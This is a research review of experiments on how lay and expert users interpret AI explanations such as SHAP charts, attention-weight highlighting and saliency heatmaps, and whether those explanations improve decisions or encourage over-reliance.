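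Xuan and colleagues' regression results show that 68% of participants correctly judged statements about what the bar chart showed, but only about 20% recognised that they could not judge statements about what it left out. Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%, so most participants must have believed they had found an answer. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who saw that the information was missing. Participants rated the bar chart as easier to understand than a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. Yet the counterfactual was less misleading. Fewer participants understood what it stated (53%), but more recognised what it left out (39%).

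The models were simple enough that every explanation was exactly faithful, so the mistakes came from the readers, not from bad scores. But the 20% figure may exaggerate the problem. Most people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and participants may have answered from that knowledge without thinking the chart showed it. People may also avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. Participants chose it for about two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four.

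In their 2026 study, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to see how the mistake happens. The participants looked at explanations of a model that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit, including a SHAP chart for one applicant. They generally read what the explanations showed correctly, but when the interviewer asked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up an assumption about how it worked and based their answer on that. For example, some judged a feature's importance from the shape of a curve that showed only how the prediction changed with that feature.

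The researchers then gave the participants more explanations, first on a dashboard and then through a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. Someone who thinks they have the answer has little reason to look at another chart, and may not notice if it contradicts them. The interviews show how the mistake can arise, but nine people are too few to estimate how common it is.

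*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results from an earlier experiment. Shapley explanations improved people's scores on tests of understanding compared with no explanation. But people wrongly thought they had learned enough from the explanations to change the outcome, though they had no information about how other values would affect it. They also overestimated how well they could apply the explanations to other cases.

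### Confidence and the whole model

People often overestimate how well they understand how something works. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their own understanding lower after having to explain a device such as a crossbow. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP scores produce the same illusion, first with 40 people supervised by a moderator, then with 107 crowd workers on their own.

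Participants acted as private lenders on a crowd-lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A cell was red if its value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP scores. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Participants could also view other loan requests or see the prediction for a borrower they invented. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages, and the table in this report shows the average ratings.

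| Stage | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any SHAP scores | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test's eight questions, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned only a little about the model. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers had lowered the rating they had given after exploring the scores.

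The moderated group fits the theory best because its ratings fell when people tried to explain the model, before anyone had marked their answers. The crowd workers lost confidence only when they saw their results, as most people would after learning that they had got five or six out of eight questions wrong. They had also rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP scores, so most of their confidence did not come from SHAP. The experiment had no group that received a different explanation, so it cannot show that SHAP creates a stronger illusion than other methods.

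The study gives better evidence of how people generalise. Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked for odd cases and built rules from them, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that more dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions. They could follow the scores for a single borrower but struggled to tell how typical that borrower was.

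Experience with machine learning does not remove these difficulties. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on 46 people who had worked with machine learning or data science, 34 of them new to explanation tools. Their model sorted Boston apartments into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, people had interpreted the explanations using their own ideas about features such as crime, so the researchers replaced the feature names with codes from F1 to F5. The codes prevented the common-sense answers that probably affected Collaris and colleagues' house-price experiment.

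Participants studied three apartments with explanations, then answered questions about new ones. Average comprehension scores were 13.73 for SHAP and 11.42 for LIME, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also predicted which price class the model would choose for two apartments that it had misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. This was a hard test, because anyone who chose an apartment's true price class would get the model's answer wrong.

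After seeing explanations of other misclassified and borderline apartments, participants were right in 23 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the test apartments were the same as before. The SHAP charts also caused a mistake because the software stretched the bars to fill the space, so a feature with a tiny effect in one chart could have a longer bar than a feature with a large effect in another. Eight participants said the changing scale had fooled them.

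### When the explanation is partly wrong

In most of these experiments, the researchers assumed the scores were accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurate an explanation was and measured what people learned from it. All 200 participants had degrees, but 134 had no technical background.

Participants saw jagged curves, each with a coloured band marking the section that a simulated AI used to classify it. The AI put a curve in class A if that section contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. Participants had to work out this rule. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so they needed the band to know where to look. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. For some groups, the researchers moved the band so that it covered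 only part of the right section.

| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. Making it less correct had little further effect. The difference between explanations that were 100% correct and 85% correct was too uncertain to count as real. Baer and colleagues did not include a group with no coloured band, so they cannot tell whether the misplaced bands misled people or just failed to help.

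A fully correct explanation was not enough for many people either. In the group that saw one, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. When asked how the AI decided, 23 people across all the groups mistook the explanation for the reason and described only the coloured band, for instance by saying that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

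Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed much of this. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, although that group did little better than chance. People's ratings correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly. The loan applicant's bars are easier to read than a band on an abstract curve, and most applicants know what debt is. But that knowledge could also keep them from noticing that the bank's scores were wrong, because a chart that showed debt as the main reason for a rejection would still look reasonable.

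### Using a tool without a test

Some tools now let people build and explain a model without writing code. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested one of them, DashAI, on ten beginners and ten experts. DashAI uses SHAP to explain single predictions and two global methods to explain the model as a whole. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the model performs. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

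All 20 participants managed to produce and analyse a permutation importance explanation, 90% did so with partial dependence and 80% with SHAP, and 90% managed to compare the three. These are good results for a tool aimed partly at beginners, though the published rates don't separate beginners from experts. Beginners rated the explanations more favourably than experts did, especially for usefulness, accuracy and trust, but the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. Experts were more likely to find the explanations incomplete.

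The study included no right-or-wrong questions about what the charts meant, so someone could complete the SHAP task and still believe that each bar shows how much they would gain by changing that feature. The beginners' high ratings for accuracy don't show that they understood the charts, since the people Xuan and colleagues tested in 2023 were most confident when they had misread the chart.

### Numeracy, graphs and training

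The experiments give little support to the complexity criticism, which implies that people who are good with numbers and graphs should make far fewer of these mistakes. Collaris and colleagues found that neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI made people noticeably better at reading any of the three formats. In the combined data from their two experiments, with 546 participants in all, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse. However, participants rated their own skills and all had a degree, so the results may not apply to people with less education.

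Xuan and colleagues included people without degrees in their 2023 study and gave all participants a short graph-reading test. Those who scored higher on it were slightly worse at judging what the explanations stated and no better at noticing what they left out. These results cover all four kinds of explanation, two of which were not charts. Education helped with both tasks, while a background in science or technology was linked to higher scores only on what the explanations stated. Neither study measured numeracy itself, so that part of the criticism remains untested.

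The mistakes fit the mismatch criticism better. People can usually find the most important feature, but they then want to know what would happen if it changed. The chart does not show this, so they answer from the length of the bar or from what they already believe. Learning to read graphs would not supply the missing information. Kumar and colleagues point out that even the people who build models have no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves, so they rely on their own idea of what the numbers mean.

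## What do lay readers learn from attention weights and highlighted words?

Highlighted text can mislead readers in two ways, even though it looks easier to read than a bar chart because it has no numbers or axes, only words in stronger and weaker colours. First, the scores behind the colours may be unfaithful to the model, and careful reading won't fix that. The long dispute over attention weights is about this problem. Second, readers may misjudge how much importance the colours give each word, even when the scores are accurate. This can happen with any saliency display, whichever method produced the scores.

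### Opposite highlighting, same output

Suppose a model rates a film review that contains the words "brilliant", "moving" and "slow". For simplicity, let each word's value vector be a single number, with positive numbers raising the rating. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

| | "brilliant" | "moving" | "slow" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 2 | −1 | |
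| First set of weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

If a designer tints the words by weight, "brilliant" stands out in the first display and "moving" in the second, but the output is the same. The two words have equal values, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the total. The tint also doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the film. In the first display, "slow" has twice the weight of "moving", even though it counts against the film.

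Each display still accurately describes its own calculation. With the first weights, deleting "brilliant" and rescaling the other two weights to sum to one lowers the output from 1.4 to 0, while deleting "moving" lowers it only to 1.33. With the second weights, "moving" is the word that matters. The second set shows that the model could have reached the same output another way, but it doesn't prove the first set wrong. Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether the existence of such alternatives is enough to discredit attention as an explanation.

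### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by how much the prediction changed when they deleted each word. They compared the rankings with a statistic that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, it averaged about 0.3. They also compared attention with a gradient-based measure, which calculates how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each word, and got 0.37. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention step, the figure was about 0.65. The mixing probably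 explains much of the difference, because by the time a recurrent network assigns a weight to a word's position, the vector there also holds information about the surrounding words.

Jain and Wallace's second test produced the best-known example in the dispute. A model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and its attention fell mainly on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals without changing the prediction. The set they found fell mainly on "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They advised against using attention to highlight the words "responsible for" a prediction.

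In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested attention weights by removing parts of the text. They studied models that sort questions by topic or predict the star rating of a review. In their main experiments, the last attention step assigned weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the model's decision in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a sentence chosen at random. The largest weight was therefore informative, but in most texts removing that sentence did not change the decision. One likely reason is that several sentences often support the same answer. When Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the decision changed, a ranking based on gradients often required fewer removals than the ranking by attention. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

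Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first test but rejected the second. They argued that the weights come from a part of the network trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text, so no single trained model had produced all the alternative weights. They also held that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

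They then trained a network to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. On film reviews, the copy was as accurate as the original. To find out whether its weights were as informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a much simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. Scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Weights given to the simple model | Film reviews | Short film-review sentences | Diabetes in hospital records |
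|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 |
| From the copy | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped, and on film reviews the copy's weights were worse than none. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, both sets of weights did equally well. These results are good evidence that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task. They are weaker evidence about a single prediction, because a word can be useful for judging film reviews in general without being the reason for the prediction on a particular review. Attention may also be unnecessary. In sorting news articles, the original network scored 0.964 with its own weights and 0.960 when the researchers forced every weight to be equal.

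Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They conceded that their copies should give pause to anyone seeking one true account of a model. A lay reader is likely to want that account. Someone who sees "waste" in dark red will probably assume the verdict depended on it, but Serrano and Smith's removal experiments suggest this would often be wrong.

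Later studies, reviewed in *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, found that whether attention explains a model's reasoning depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that attention did not explain a network's reasoning when it classified a single text, but that this result did not hold for translation or for comparing two texts. Mohankumar and colleagues found that in several datasets a significant share of the attention went to punctuation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed that attention weights are not Shapley values, so a sentence coloured by attention shows a different quantity from one coloured by SHAP.

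### Current language models

The networks of 2019 mostly had one set of attention weights to display. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, or 672 sets, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). The paper calls the question still contested and notes that most earlier tests used models that classify text rather than write it.

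Recent work is mostly sceptical of the raw weights. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists the assumptions behind reading them as links between words. One is that a position deep in the network still represents the word that started there, although every layer has mixed in information from other positions. Attention rollout partly addresses this by multiplying the tables of weights from successive layers to trace information back to the original words. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that displays of raw attention are unreliable as causal explanations, then discusses rollout and a related method, attention flow. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that tracing attention across layers agrees better with deletion tests than the raw weights do, and that combining attention with gradients generally works better than attention alone. Other researchers no longer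 rely on the weights and instead remove components of the model and observe what changes, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes.

The most useful evidence on whether attention weights can still serve as explanations comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). The researchers wanted to identify which parts of a document influenced a model's answer, and counted a part as influential if removing it made the answer less likely. Earlier work had found that attention identified these parts accurately in some models and very badly in others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues thought the problem was treating all attention heads alike. In one example, a model read a report of an American football game and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put large weights on 27, 21 and 25,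 the three distances the model mentioned, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

Their method gives each attention head a coefficient for how much to rely on it. It learns the coefficients from training examples by deleting random parts of the text and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. For a new answer, it only has to add up the attention weights using those coefficients. It was about as accurate as methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, with a fraction of the computation, even for models where a plain average over the heads did badly.

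Attention weights in current models contain information about how much each word influences the output, but a designer first has to calibrate them against the effect of deleting words. Readers can't tell whether anyone has done this, because calibrated and uncalibrated weights produce the same kind of coloured text.

### How people read the colours

Calibration wouldn't help if readers misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how 50 crowd workers interpreted them. Each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, which an AI had supposedly classified as positive or negative. Stronger red marked words that had been more important. For one word in each sentence, participants were asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?"

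The colours were random and differed from person to person. There was no real model whose reasoning participants could guess, so only the colours should have affected their ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect, so people could generally tell a strongly marked word from a faint one, but other factors also shifted the ratings. Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI, then with 60 people and scores calculated from a real model.

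| Factor that shifted the ratings | Reviews, random colours | German fact-checking, random colours | Reviews, scores from a real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Emotional strength of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | yes | no | yes |

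Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters in English, probably because they fill a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because participants had more shades to compare and were less sure which one was the maximum. Participants also gave the same shade of red gradually higher ratings as they worked through the sentences.

In the first experiment, participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words. Schuff and colleagues think participants partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to themselves. One participant couldn't see why a full stop should matter and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". That may be sensible scepticism about an AI, but it defeats the purpose of a display meant to reveal when a model relies on something odd.

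In the third experiment, Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. One replaced the colours with a small bar for each word, so that long words no longer had a larger coloured area, and this removed the effect of word length. The other used the first experiment's results to adjust the colours, making them stronger for words that people tend to underrate and weaker for words they overrate. This flattened the upward drift over time, although the drift under ordinary colours was already not statistically significant in this experiment. It also distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither correction removed most of the other effects.

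In a follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems. They asked 100 lay participants to rate words in sentences from Wikipedia. For example, "York" in "New York" might seem more important if "New" has a stronger colour.

With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase instead made the word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, both effects appeared, but came from the right-hand neighbour in a phrase, so the direction of the influence is hard to predict for a new display. The experiment also reproduced the effects of word length and repeated exposure. Jacovi and colleagues present the experiment as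 proof that such influences exist in one plausible setting, and question whether single words are the right unit to colour. A person reads "New York" as one name, but a model's scores may divide its importance unequally between the two words.

These experiments measured only how important people thought each word was, not whether they could predict what the model would do.

### Displays in a working task

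In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested attention displays with five medical experts, who each classified 200 research articles by type of study, such as a randomised trial or a systematic review. A model suggested a category for each article and gave its probability. Three versions of the display showed the model's attention to words in the article's summary, using background colour, the darkness of the text or the length of a bar under each word. A fourth version had no marks.

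The experts mostly found the marks unhelpful. For systematic reviews, they rated the background colour 2.58 out of 5 on average and the bars 1.75. Ratings for other kinds of article were similar or lower. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4, whichever display they saw. Background colour took the least effort, scoring 42.4 (lower is better), compared with 49.7 for plain text and 56.5 for bars. Plain text caused the least frustration, possibly because the experts already knew that interface.

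The bars did badly in Carvallo and colleagues' study, although they had removed the word-length effect in Schuff and colleagues' study. Users can read a display more accurately and still find it annoying. The low ratings may also reflect the scores themselves, because Carvallo and colleagues averaged the weights across all heads of the last layer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe that kind of averaging as unreliable. A better choice of heads might have marked more relevant words.

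All five participants were medical experts who could judge a study's design from its summary, and they probably used the marks to check a conclusion they could reach on their own. The result is only indirect evidence about lay people, who might rely on the marks more or find them even less useful. It is also weak evidence about medical experts in general, because the study had only five participants and one kind of task. The ratings measure how helpful the marks seemed, not whether they improved the classifications.

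To test what people learn about an image model, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, including some of its mistakes. Half also saw heatmaps of the areas that had counted for or against each result.

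Participants who saw heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and guessing would give 50%. Across all groups, participants predicted correctly for 79.4% of the pictures in which the network correctly detected the animal. They did worse than guessing on its mistakes, predicting correctly for 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of missed animals. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

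The heatmaps did change what participants noticed. When asked which features the network responded to, participants who had seen heatmaps named things like ears, legs and outlines in 84% of their answers, compared with 55% for those who had not. They mentioned backgrounds and image quality less often, which could be a disadvantage because a heatmap cannot mark a property of the whole picture, such as poor lighting, even if it caused the mistake. The study required participants to have a technical background, so it too is only indirect evidence about lay people, though it gives little reason to expect them to do better. Heatmaps have helped factory workers and radiologists, but they were inspecting images rather than predicting the network's behaviour.

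Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared machine highlights with human ones. They used two gradient-based methods rather than attention weights because the reliability of attention weights is disputed. In an online experiment, 136 participants judged whether an AI had answered questions about short passages correctly. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and different groups saw different explanations. In one group, the highlights and answers came from earlier human participants, although everyone believed an AI had produced them.

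Participants rated the human highlights as clearly more helpful than the machine ones, and the larger of the two gaps was 1.2 points out of 5. But they were no better at judging the answers when they had the human highlights.

| Highlighting | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Machine, integrated gradients | 81% |
| Machine, conservative LRP | 73% |
| Human | 72% |
| Only the answer marked | 72% |
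| None | 79% |

Each group had only about 15 people, so these differences could be due to chance. The experiment can't show that the least popular highlights worked best, but it gives no sign that any highlighting worked better than plain text. The passages were under 200 words, and highlights might save more effort in a long document.

Readers' preference for the human highlights shows why asking them which explanation is best can mislead. People had marked the words that supported their own answers, so their highlights could not have been faithful to a model. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers approve of highlights that match the ones they would have made. The researchers noticed the same tendency in themselves while preparing the machine highlights. Participants who trusted the AI more or found its explanations more helpful tended to judge its answers less accurately. But half of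 the answers were wrong, so suspicion helped participants more than it would have with a reliable system.

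## Do these explanations help non-experts make better decisions?

Reading a chart correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. A loan officer may understand both bars on the refused applicant's chart and still not know whether 20% is a sensible prediction for this person. The chart improves the officer's decisions only if it helps them tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones.

Researchers distinguish over-reliance, which is following a model's advice when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer follows 70% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. The officer decides correctly in 56 of the 80 cases where the model is right and in 6 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 62 in all. If a chart explaining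 the recommendations persuades the officer to follow 90% of both kinds, the total rises to 74 (72 + 2). The officer is more accurate only because they follow the model more often, and they now catch 2 of its errors instead of 6.

Some experiments ask people to decide once before they see the model's advice and again afterwards, to find out how often the advice changes their minds. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

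weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the prediction outright, which is good only if the prediction was accurate.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the classic test of whether understanding a model leads to better decisions. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, maintenance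 fee and distance from the subway, and everyone in the main groups also saw the same predicted prices.

Only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, while others had one that used all eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights and half saw only its prediction. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights could calculate its prediction themselves: $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The weights are not SHAP scores, but showing them tests whether such explanations help non-experts under good conditions, because the weights reveal the entire model and so cannot be unfaithful to it.

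In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw it and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely the two groups followed the model.

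The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's errors. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, but the model still added the full $350,000 for each bathroom. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Participants with a model estimated that apartment's price less accurately than a comparison group without one, and those who saw the model's weights did worse than those who didn't.

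The other apartment was invented. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted a price of about $1.5 million. Here too, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who had no idea how it worked, even though they could see exactly why the predicted price was so high.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people follow the simple, visible model more closely? | Did people correct errors less when weights were visible? |
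|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | no | yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | no | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | no | no |
| 4 | 800 | Warning about odd apartments for half the participants | not tested | yes without the warning, no with it |

The answers in the last column refer to the invented apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then saw each estimate again next to the model's prediction, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that people who had already studied an apartment on their own were more likely to have noticed its odd layout. The other is that they saw their own estimate, whereas participants in the first two experiments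 saw their guess of what the model would predict. In those experiments, people who understood the model well had guessed a high price, which may have pulled their final estimate up.

The fourth experiment removed those guesses. Half of the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The message lowered their estimates, which no longer differed significantly between people who saw the weights and people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the layout.

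That is plausible, but the message would have lowered the estimates whatever the cause of the mistake, because it told people what to do. Seeing a price per bathroom may instead have given people a reason to accept the total. The evidence for overload is stronger for ordinary apartments. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the data, but the pattern appeared both times.

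This gives the complexity criticism some support, since people coped better with two weights than with eight. But simplifying has limits. People understood the two-weight display, which was about as simple as an explanation can be, but they made no better decisions with it than with a model whose workings were hidden.

### Faith in numbers

Numbers can also impress people who do not understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) gives an example from an earlier study by Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues. People with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but one produced sentences justifying each action, another produced sentences without a justification, and the third displayed only numbers.

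The numbers were Q-values, a robot's estimates of how good each available action would be. They can show that one action scored higher than another but not why. Participants didn't know what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to, so they could learn almost nothing from them. Both groups still took the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

Their reasons differed. People with an AI background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and one said that it had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected to use the numbers later, for example to work out what had gone wrong, even though they couldn't make sense of them yet. People without an AI background inferred intelligence from the "cryptic incomprehensibility" of the numbers.

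Ehsan and Riedl don't report how many people reasoned in each way, and participants judged the robots without having to act on their advice. Unlabelled Q-values are also much harder to understand than a bar marked "debt". The study is therefore better evidence of why people might trust a chart they can't read than of how often they do. It does suggest that training in AI changes why people misplace their trust but doesn't stop them from doing so.

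### Better ratings, same decisions

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with one another and with no explanation in an experiment with 286 crowd workers. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about what each person would probably prefer or do. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each of the 14 main questions and was wrong on five of them. Depending on their group, participants also saw an explanation, such as relevance scores for the facts in the description, a small decision tree, similar past cases, or a counterfactual explanation of what would have made another answer more likely.

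The type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions (right or wrong) or how long they took. It did affect their ratings of the assistant in a 30-question survey on how understandable and useful its explanations were. Out of 210 points, counterfactual explanations averaged 177, feature importance 167, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145. Only counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation.

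With about 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, and participants could often answer the questions using common sense, without the assistant. Silva and colleagues base their conclusion that explainability improves performance on the finding that people who gave higher ratings also answered slightly more questions correctly. But that correlation was weak (0.15), and the assistant was right on nine of the 14 questions, so people who liked it enough to follow it would have tended to score well.

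### A few seconds per explanation

An explanation can't improve a decision if nobody reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting feature importance, but changed their plan when they saw how little time people spent on the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, using information such as grades, family background and debt. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

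The analysis covers 283 people. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw the same kind of scores as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation shown to some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

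This was a harsh test because the instruction came with the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, they took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, so they seem to have taken the task seriously. But following the AI every time would have been about as accurate, and people who took longer to make their final choice were no more accurate.

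The cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice show whether the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Ideally, people would switch often when the AI was right and rarely when it was wrong.

| Group | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 34% | 48% |
| Written description, no AI experience | 73.3% | 76.7% |
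| Written description, AI experience | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The written description was very persuasive to people without AI experience, but it persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience who saw the bar chart followed bad advice slightly more often than good advice. These results come from an exploratory analysis, and some rest on few cases because the AI was wrong only four times in 15. Spillner and colleagues also tested the bar chart and the written description in a second round of the study, with a different AI from the one used for the highlighting, so the differences between formats may not be due to format alone.

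Asking people to decide first may reduce over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked the measures less. Deciding first could also make people reject good advice as well as bad, since Spillner's participants were less likely to switch the longer they had spent on their first choice.

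### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two randomised experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The participants were professionals in their field but not AI specialists. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers also saw a heatmap marking where a defect might be. All of them had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

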